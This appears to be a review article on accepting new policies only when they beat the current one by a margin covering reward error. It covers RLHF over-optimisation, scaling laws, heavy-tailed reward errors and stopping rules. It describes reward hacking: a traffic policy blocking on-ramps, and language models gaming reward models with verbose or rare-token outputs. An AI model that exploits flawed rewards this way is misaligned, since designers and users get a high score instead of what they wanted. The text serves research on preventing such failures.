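# Requiring improvement over the current policy instead of optimality when the reward is flawed

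## Imperfect rewards and the improvement-margin rule

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Its designers choose the reward, and for most practical tasks it captures only part of what they want. A system trained hard on such a reward can end up worse by the designers' own standards than it was at the start, even as its score rises. One response is to adopt a new policy only if it beats the current one by a margin wide enough to cover the errors in the reward, instead of looking for the policy with the highest score. This rule has no single founding paper. Versions of it appear in research on medical treatment rules, automated driving and language model training, and they differ a good deal in what they guarantee.

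### Policies, rewards and distances

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that determines what a system does in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The return of a policy is the average reward it collects over a run, with later steps counting for less. For a policy that drives cars in a simulator, the return might be the average speed of the traffic.

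Average speed is also a good example of a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers care about but cannot fully write down. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study a simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed seems sensible to maximise. But the policy that maximises it uses the autonomous cars to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, while the cars on the ramps stop completely and their commute times grow without limit. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking, which they define as when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. The benchmark in this definition is therefore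 an existing policy rather than the best possible one.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits, again with later steps discounted. A car standing indefinitely on an on-ramp has almost no weight in the occupancy measure of human drivers and a great deal in that of the blocking policy. If μ is the occupancy measure and R the reward, the return is a weighted average over all states s and actions a:

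J = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

Two measures of distance between policies will recur. The KL divergence of a new policy q from an old policy p is the average of the logarithm of q/p over what q does. The chi-squared divergence is the average of q/p − 1 over the same behaviour. Suppose that p gives a certain response once in 100 times and q always gives it. The KL divergence is then about 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If p gave that response only once in 10,000 times, the KL divergence would double to 9.2, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to 9,999. Either measure can compare actions situation by situation or compare whole occupancy measures. The choice can matter because small differences in actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that tends to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy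 but leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The most familiar learned proxy comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out its stages. Developers first train a model to imitate responses written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt: asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator preferred the latter. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model r, under the assumption that the probability of preferring response y to response y' is a logistic function of r(y) − r(y'). Finally they adjust the language model to maximise

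average of r − τ × (KL divergence from the reference policy),

where the reference policy is usually the model from the imitation stage and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also clips each update so that the new policy stays near the one just before it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. RLHF therefore restrains the policy twice, once with respect to the original model and once with respect to the current one. Neither restraint is yet a test of whether the update was an improvement.

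Over-optimisation is the stage at which further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in nearly these terms. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey. He explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't fully match the goal. His examples include verbose, confident answers that help nobody and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Testing on more held-out prompts would not expose either fault if the same reward model scored the answers.

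### The rule

Write p for the current policy and q for a candidate to replace it. Let J be the return under the true reward and J' the return under the proxy. The rule is to accept q only if

J'(q) − J'(p) > B(p, q),

where B(p, q) is an upper bound on how far the proxy gain can overstate the true gain:

[J'(q) − J'(p)] − [J(q) − J(p)] ≤ B(p, q).

Rearranging the second line gives J(q) − J(p) ≥ J'(q) − J'(p) − B(p, q). The first line makes the right-hand side positive, so any policy that passes is truly better than p. If none passes, p stays in place. The difficulty is finding a B that is both valid and small enough for some policy to pass.

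The bound concerns the error of a difference, which can be far smaller than the error of the reward itself. Let e(s, a) be the proxy reward minus the true reward, so that e is positive where the proxy overrates. Then the overstatement equals

Σ [μ_q(s, a) − μ_p(s, a)] e(s, a).

Since each occupancy measure sums to one, any constant in e cancels when we compare policies. A proxy that overrates everything by a thousand points raises every policy's score by a thousand points, so the differences between policies stay the same. This helps in RLHF because annotators only compare responses, and Liu and colleagues point out that such data can identify only reward differences. An offset that varies from prompt to prompt also cancels when p and q answer the same prompts.

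The same formula weights the error at each state by how much more or less often q visits that state than p does. High average accuracy is therefore not enough to make a reward model reliable. It can be nearly perfect on everything p produces and still be badly wrong about q, if q mostly gives responses that p hardly ever gave.

A cruder test would bound each policy's return separately and accept q only if its worst plausible return exceeded the best plausible return of p. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that this test can reject a policy that is better in every possible world. The paper treats the reward as known and the environment's response to actions as uncertain, but the same arithmetic applies when the reward is uncertain. In one example, the baseline policy earns 2 in one possible world and 1 in the other. A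 candidate that chooses at random between two actions earns 2.5 and 1.5, which is 0.5 better in each world. The separate test rejects the candidate because its worst case, 1.5, is below the baseline's best case, 2. It would also reject the baseline as a replacement for itself. Taking the difference within each world, and then the minimum of those differences, gives the correct guaranteed gain of 0.5.

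Where the only uncertainty is statistical, the rule becomes an ordinary hypothesis test. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, apply it to rules for deciding which patients or customers receive a treatment. They split the data in two, use one part to propose a candidate and the other to estimate its gain over the baseline, and adopt the candidate only if

estimated gain − z × σ/√n > 0,

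where n is the size of the test set, σ the estimated standard deviation and z a number fixed by the level of confidence. The improvement margin is z × σ/√n. It widens with the number of candidates: at a 5 per cent error rate z is about 1.64 for a single candidate, and with the correction that Sawarni and colleagues use it becomes about 2.33 for five, since a search through more options has more chances to find one that looks good by luck. In their simulations, with more than 2,000 repetitions, the procedure kept false acceptances at or below 5 per cent. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar test over and over. A candidate driving policy replaces the current one when the lower confidence bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, and it then serves as the policy to beat in the next round.

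Even when the reward has no flaws, asking for improvement can take less evidence than asking for optimality. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) prove in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* that finding an optimal policy takes at least as many observations as finding one that beats a simple baseline, and in some cases strictly more. For example, if a treatment makes almost no difference to some group of patients, it takes an enormous sample to learn which choice is best for them. An optimal policy has to get that choice right, but a policy can still improve on the baseline by keeping it for that group and making better choices for others.

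### A floor and a target

The rule as described so far doesn't specify how hard to search for q. The margin can be read as a floor that a candidate must clear, however intense the search, or as a target at which the search stops. Research on choosing something good enough includes approaches similar to both. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, set a threshold and look for performance above it. The agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) aim to bring the expected total of their evaluation inside a chosen range, so overshooting is also a failure.

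The difference is decisive when the reward is flawed, because requiring the same minimum proxy gain, m, from every candidate gives no protection against the flaws. The policy with the highest proxy return has the largest proxy gain, so it meets the requirement if any policy does. It is also the policy whose score is most likely to come from errors in the reward.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A generator has three possible outputs for a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so its average true quality is 0.743. The proxy reward mixes true quality with a spurious score and is highest for the rare third output. A policy that always gives the third output therefore meets any fixed minimum for proxy reward that a policy can meet, but its true quality is only 0.4. Under the original probabilities,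 the proxy is still positively correlated with true quality, because it ranks the first output above the second and the third is rare. If the designers shift probability slightly towards outputs with high proxy reward, average true quality changes in proportion to that correlation, so it rises. If they continue, nearly all of the probability moves to the third output and average true quality falls. Experiments with learned reward models have found the same rise and fall.

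One remedy is to let the margin grow with distance from p. The overstatement formula above is a covariance, taken over the behaviour of p, between the error e and the ratio of the two occupancy measures. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

overstatement ≤ (standard deviation of e under p) × √(chi-squared divergence of q from p),

provided that q does nothing to which p gives zero probability. In the three-output example the chi-squared divergence is about 1.04 for the policy that always gives the first output and 49 for the one that always gives the third. After the square root, the exploiting policy has to show a proxy gain almost seven times as large. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound with a penalty of this kind, on the assumption that the proxy and true reward are correlated over the behaviour of the base policy. Since it covers the worst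 case, such a margin will also turn away some candidates that are truly better, and it may turn away all of them. A related precaution limits the search itself: in learning from fixed data sets, according to *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), conservative algorithms consider only policies whose estimated improvement is a safe guide to their true improvement.

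The other remedy is to treat the margin as a target and stop once the proxy gain reaches it. In the example, a gradual search from the original generator would then stop after a modest shift, perhaps on the rising side of the curve. This is not guaranteed, because the target fixes the final score but not how the policy reaches it. A generator can reach the same gain by usually behaving as before and sometimes giving the bad third output. Stopping early limits how often it can do so, but for the gain to be genuine, the target must still exceed the error bound at the place where the search stops. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a similar worry about a method that chooses at random among good-enough actions drawn from a trusted distribution. The method makes extreme options improbable, but somebody has to supply the distribution and estimate the error.

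### Three sources of error

In practice, the designers can only estimate even the proxy return of q before running it. The margin must cover both the gap between the estimated and actual proxy gain and the gap between the actual proxy gain and the true gain. The first gap has two different causes, so there are three sources of error.

Too little data is the best understood source of error. The error of an estimate from n test observations shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the lower confidence bound of Sawarni and colleagues accounts only for this error. If the traffic engineers had run such a test on average speed, more data would have made them more certain that blocking the on-ramps was an improvement.

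Estimates of long-run value can be wrong when actions have delayed consequences. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually fit a value function, which predicts the future reward from each state, to the states that the current policy visits. A new policy visits different states, so the proxy gain can be wrong even if the reward for every step is exactly right. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) derives an improvement bound with one penalty for this shift in states and another for the value function's error on the training data. The well-known earlier bounds are narrower in scope, and one of them assumes that the value function has no error. Small policy updates limit the shift but make improvement very slow.

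The last source is a reward that would be wrong even with unlimited data. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore distinguish their problem, a misspecified reward function, from learning on a fixed data set, where the obstacle is poor coverage, meaning that the data do not represent the new policy's behaviour. This distinction is less clear for a learned reward. Lambert lists both estimation error, from overfitting the reward model, and approximation error, from a reward model that cannot fit the preferences. Only estimation error goes away with more comparisons. No number of comparisons would close the gap between what paid annotators prefer and what users need. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that optimisation makes the problem worse, because each change in the policy also changes where the reward model has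 to extrapolate.

Bounding this last error requires either an assumption about how the proxy and true reward are related near the current policy, or fresh human judgements of what the new policy does. The proxy's own scores cannot provide a bound, however many there are. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink from one round to the next.

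## How much optimisation a learned reward can bear

Stopping short of the maximum makes sense only if optimisation brings a worthwhile gain before the decline begins. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gain and the decline for language models, and most later work starts from their curves. They used a large reward model, the gold model, instead of human annotators and treated its scores as the true reward. The true reward has to be estimated at many points along each run, and using human comparisons for this would have been too expensive.

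### The gold-model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policies were versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already fine-tuned on demonstrations written by people. Most had 1.2 billion parameters.

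They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. The first was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm with clipped updates. The second was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 samples and 10 for 60,000.

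Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and set the original policy's gold reward to zero. The measured curves then fit two formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The constant a sets the early rise, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different functional forms, not by deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably fails for very small updates, which are the ones a cautious rule would make.

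The peaks follow by setting the slopes to zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at

d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, and the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b exp(a/b − 1).

Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. Any policy further out is worse than the original. Stopping early sacrifices much less. At half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak, the formulas give 75 per cent of the maximum gain for best-of-n and about 85 per cent for reinforcement learning. A designer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore has good reason to aim well below the best estimate of it.

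Larger proxies tolerated more optimisation, mainly because b fell smoothly as they grew. More data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size did little better than chance. The gold reward rose and fell over a much larger range of KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so a KL limit tuned for one method doesn't carry over to the other. The two methods look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward. This somewhat supports measuring optimisation by proxy gain, as an improvement margin does, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold reward.

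More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that when they ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of different strengths, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would have. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. They warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings that researchers choose by hand, and they mostly used the defaults.

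They also observed that PPO's built-in restraint on distance from a recent policy seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the original one, though they did not know why. This is weak evidence for comparing with the current policy, because the observation is unexplained and comes from a single setup.

### Why the winner disappoints

Some of the gap between proxy and gold reward comes from selection alone. Suppose that, for each of 100 candidate responses, the true value and the proxy's error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The proxy score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.5 on average, so the highest-scoring response scores about 3.5. Value and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that score on average, and the response's true value is only about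 1.8. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

With both averages set to zero, the general formula for independent normal value and error is

expected true value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error).

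Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier classification of failures under Goodhart's law. The law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect shrinks gains but cannot reverse them, because the fraction is always positive. With 10,000 candidates, the winner would score about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7. If all reward errors were of this kind, more optimisation would always help, and a designer who wanted only improvement would need no margin.

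The gold reward did fall in the experiments, so another effect must have been involved. Gao and colleagues think it was mostly extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy's scores for them are less reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps.

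### Heavy-tailed errors and KL limits

Occasional enormous errors are another possible cause. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse the case in which the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if

exp(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed.

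Their central theorem applies when the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite average under the reference policy. For any target M and any KL limit ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. One such policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant large enough to bring the average above M. These responses contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times the logarithm of one over their original probability. Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

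Suppose, for instance, that the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference policy. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in 100 gains at least 10 in average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Another policy could go for scores above 100,000 and produce them only once in 10,000 responses. It also gains at least 10, but its KL divergence is about 0.0024. (The chi-squared divergence moves the other way, from about 100,000 to 10 million.)

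If the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, every KL limit, however tight, allows policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward. As the limit tightens, the true reward of these policies may be no better than that of the reference policy. A KL limit therefore does not bound how far the proxy can overstate a gain, and adding a fixed improvement margin does not protect against such overstatement.

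The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy or that the true reward will collapse. When the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps its average close to the starting value. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let the reward and the divergence grow together. They are more worried about a hard cap, because a policy at its cap can still raise the proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme and giving up some quality in its ordinary responses. They support this concern with a toy model rather than a proof.

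Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit. The same split between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors appears when a system picks at random among all responses scoring above a threshold, which they suggest as a model of an agent that accepts anything good enough. When errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, raising the threshold eventually brings average true value back to that of the reference policy. Such an agent can therefore fail in the same way as a maximiser if its threshold is too high.

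Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best one they found 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence above 13, whereas the exploits in the theorem gain large rewards at a small divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Still, heavy tails do not look like the best explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that error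 and true value depend on each other.

### Declines without heavy tails

Selecting harder on a flawed reward can lower accuracy even without heavy-tailed distributions, if the spread of scores depends on whether a response is correct. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies problems whose answers can be checked. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that scores are normally distributed within each group, that correct responses have the higher average, and that wrong responses are more spread out. With few samples the averages matter most, so selection helps. But the top score in a large group lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the group's average, so the highest-scoring response eventually tends to be a wrong one. As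 n grows, accuracy rises at first and later falls towards zero.

The two top scores draw level at about

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

n* only approximates the number of samples at which accuracy peaks, and it is extremely sensitive to its inputs. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7, but if the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead, n* is nearly 3,000. A modest mistake in estimating the spread can therefore change the safe number of samples several hundredfold.

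Yano and colleagues tested the account on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses per pair, scored by six reward models. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more. Accuracy rose and then fell in some settings, and levelled off or kept improving in others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both studies checked responses against known answers, so the decline is not an artefact of judging them with a reward model.

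For best-of-n and similar methods, under conditions that include a bounded true reward, Khalaf and colleagues prove that the average true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Although they call the theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, it also allows steady improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) draws on the same analysis to stress that an imperfect proxy does not by itself determine which of these patterns occurs. Because the average changes direction at most once, taking more samples will not raise it again after it has risen and begun to fall.

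Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so making their upper tail heavier without changing their order leaves its choices unchanged. *Whether or Where?* (2026) measures how true value varies with score rank, which such a change does not affect either. The size of extreme scores matters more in reinforcement learning, where a single huge reward can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

More general theories describe what happens to any goal as selection on a proxy grows stronger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free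 and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the earlier assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the result is what they call the benign case, in which the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy among the top scorers falls to zero.

In a constructed harmful case, large errors occur mainly where the true value is small. Selecting on the proxy then drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what the work on independent errors would suggest. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which responses the proxy overrates as well as the tail of the error.

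*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from this line of work that, because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know how the discrepancy is distributed or locate the breaking point in advance. It regards the strong form as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and calls for a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. The claim about the breaking point is more convincing, given how sensitive n* is even in a very simple model. The claim about the default is weaker, since the theorems cover particular families of distributions and the measured reward models looked light-tailed. Even if nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, it may still be detectable as optimisation increases. Khalaf and colleagues choose n from a sample of responses with known true rewards, and designers who can obtain such a sample can watch for the point where the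 true reward starts to fall.

### How the limit grows with data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. In its model the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, no policy can gain more than

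σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A KL divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of exp(K) draws. But M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The smaller of exp(K) and 2M therefore limits how much the policy can improve. This means the KL limit should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and squaring that number raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 41 per cent.

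The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks and a curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, a difference too small for the statistical test to distinguish. Growth in proportion to √M or M fitted much worse. Returns to data therefore probably diminish steeply, whatever the exact formula.

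The ceiling doesn't imply a decline. To show that a policy can come close to it, the proof uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy doesn't overstate the winner's reward on average. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, halving every score would have the same effect. The same response would win, but its score would be about 1.8, which matches its true reward on average. With such a proxy, any expected proxy gain would be an expected true gain, and the improvement margin could be zero. Reward models trained in the usual way aren't guaranteed to have this property.

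Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the language model directly on the comparisons. Quality declined at higher KL divergences much as it does in RLHF, often before training had gone through the data once. Policy size may matter more for these methods than it does with a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues found that a policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than one of 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this comparison covers only two sizes, and that under direct alignment a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimises less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

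### What a gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues state that their setup captures only the mismatch between a proxy and the labels it learned from, not the mismatch between those labels and what people want. Annotators may prefer an answer that merely looks right, as in their example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. If the gold model has a similar weakness, the experiment counts such mistakes as correct. The measured decline therefore shows how poorly a small reward model matches a larger one when a policy is optimised against the small one. People could already have judged the policy to be getting worse while the gold reward was still rising.

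The problem is worse if the gold and proxy models share their faults, and Gao and colleagues mention the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. All their reward models were built on the GPT-3 architecture. The newer scaling study uses different model families for its gold model and its proxies, which probably helps, but it too does not test human preferences, and it does not cover policies trained by reinforcement learning. When random noise changed about a third of its preference labels, the trend held with a slightly looser fit. But a preference for confident wrong answers that most annotators share would not average out over many comparisons as random noise does.

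Problems with checkable answers avoid the difficulty, but we can learn little from them about helpfulness, tact or anything else that only people can judge. The policy's capability also matters. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that their scaling laws may not hold for systems that can.

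## Stopping before the optimum

Gao and colleagues could see where the true reward peaked because they had a gold model. Designers who have only the proxy need another way to decide when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from geometry. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If that limit is correct, the true reward cannot fall before the search stops.

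### Why the true reward starts to fall

With finitely many states and actions, an occupancy measure has one number for each state-action pair, so each policy is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. Since the return is a weighted sum of rewards, a reward function defines a direction in this space. A policy's return depends only on how far its point lies in that direction, so maximising a reward means going to the furthest corner.

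Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle θ between the proxy reward and the true reward, after removing the parts of each that cancel when policies are compared, such as a constant. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose the search always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the interior of the polytope, it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises as long as θ is below 90°. At a face, it has to turn because the probability of some action has reached zero. Moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

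For example, suppose a policy chooses once between options A, B and C, which have true rewards of 0, 3 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. The proxy correctly ranks A last but swaps the other two. A search that starts by choosing each option equally often will choose A less often and increase its use of C faster than its use of B. When it stops choosing A, it chooses B 40 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent, and the average true reward has risen from 1.67 to 2.4. After that, the search can raise the proxy reward only by replacing B with C, which eventually lowers the average true reward to 2. The proxy is as accurate as it was at the start, but the search has already made all the improvements on which the two rewards agree.

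Karwowski and colleagues prove that on such a path the angle between the path and the proxy can only grow from one turn to the next, so a decline becomes more likely as optimisation continues. They expect most training algorithms to follow roughly similar paths.

### The angle criterion

Let α be the angle between a step and the proxy. The true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, so it is at most α + θ away from the step. A step lowers the true reward only if it makes an angle of more than 90° with it. The step is therefore safe if α + θ is at most 90°, or equivalently if cos α ≥ sin θ. Written in terms of returns, moving from p to q is safe if

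J'(q) − J'(p) ≥ sin θ × L × D(p, q),

where D is the straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures and L is the length of the proxy reward, treated as an arrow. The right-hand side is an improvement margin that grows with distance. If the gain is any smaller, some reward within θ of the proxy ranks p above q, so designers who know only θ cannot safely use a smaller margin.

The search stops before the first step that fails the test. In the example, θ is about 38° and the margin is 1.34 per unit of distance. The first step passes because it gains 2.16 per unit, but the second gains only 0.71, so the search stops at the peak. On paths where the gain per unit of distance never increases, Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. On other paths the search may stop too early, but it still avoids over-optimisation.

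The guarantee depends on the limit for θ. If the designers in the example had believed the angle was at most 15°, the margin would have been 0.56 per unit, the second step would have passed and the true reward would have fallen to 2. In the worst case, a limit that is too low gives no more protection than unrestrained optimisation. Setting the limit too high is safe but can stop the search sooner than necessary. Even a correct limit can prevent a gain, because the rule guards against every reward within the angle. If C had been the best option, stopping would have missed an improvement.

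Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ either from how the proxy was learned and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. They don't test either suggestion in their experiments.

### What the guarantee cost

The experiments used small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and environments with random transitions. For each environment, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. Of the 30,400 cases, 19.3 per cent showed over-optimisation. None did under the angle criterion, although the calculation failed numerically in 320 cases. The result is mainly a check on the theorem, since the researchers knew both rewards and could calculate the angle.

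Stopping early lost an average of about 10 per cent of the true reward in the random environments, 20 per cent in the trees, 30 per cent in the ordinary grids and 44 per cent in the grids with a cliff. Losses varied widely around these averages, with a median of only about 0.1 per cent in the random environments and losses of more than 71 per cent in a quarter of the cliff runs. In about four-fifths of all cases there was no decline, so stopping early could only do harm. Where there was a decline, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early helped on average only if the decline would have exceeded about a fifth of the full range of true reward. This estimate is rough at best, because the line explains less than a quarter of the variation.

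In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that drawing reward functions at random is an extremely dubious assumption. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, which makes conflict between the rewards look normal. A proxy that people designed for a purpose should usually be closer to what they want. The blending partly addresses this objection, because it produces small angles as well as large ones. Still, the 19.3 per cent figure applies to this way of sampling rewards and is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail. The objection does not affect the stopping guarantee, which holds for any pair of rewards within the angle.

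Another reader objected that assuming a limit on the angle excludes the usual problem, a proxy that works in familiar situations and fails completely outside them. A bounty on dead snakes, for example, works until people start farming snakes. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, whether or not anybody visits them. The angle between the bounty and its purpose may therefore be large even if the two agree on everything that snake hunters normally do. The reply answers the objection, but it also shows how easily designers could set θ too low by looking only at ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues instead measure agreement over the behaviour of an existing policy, which designers can observe.

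Computing the criterion exactly is also impractical in large environments, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. An environment with two actions and 20 states already has more than a million. Karwowski and colleagues therefore approximated the path even in their small environments. For a language model, the states are all the texts it might have written so far, so any version of the rule would need much cruder approximations.

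### Score thresholds in constrained RLHF

A simpler approach is to stop at a particular proxy score. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards that combine several reward models, each of which scores a different aspect of a response. Each component has a score, called its proxy point, beyond which further increases no longer correspond to better responses. Designers find these points by training a policy in the ordinary way, having a gold evaluator judge it during training, and noting the component scores at which its quality peaks. They then train again with those scores as limits.

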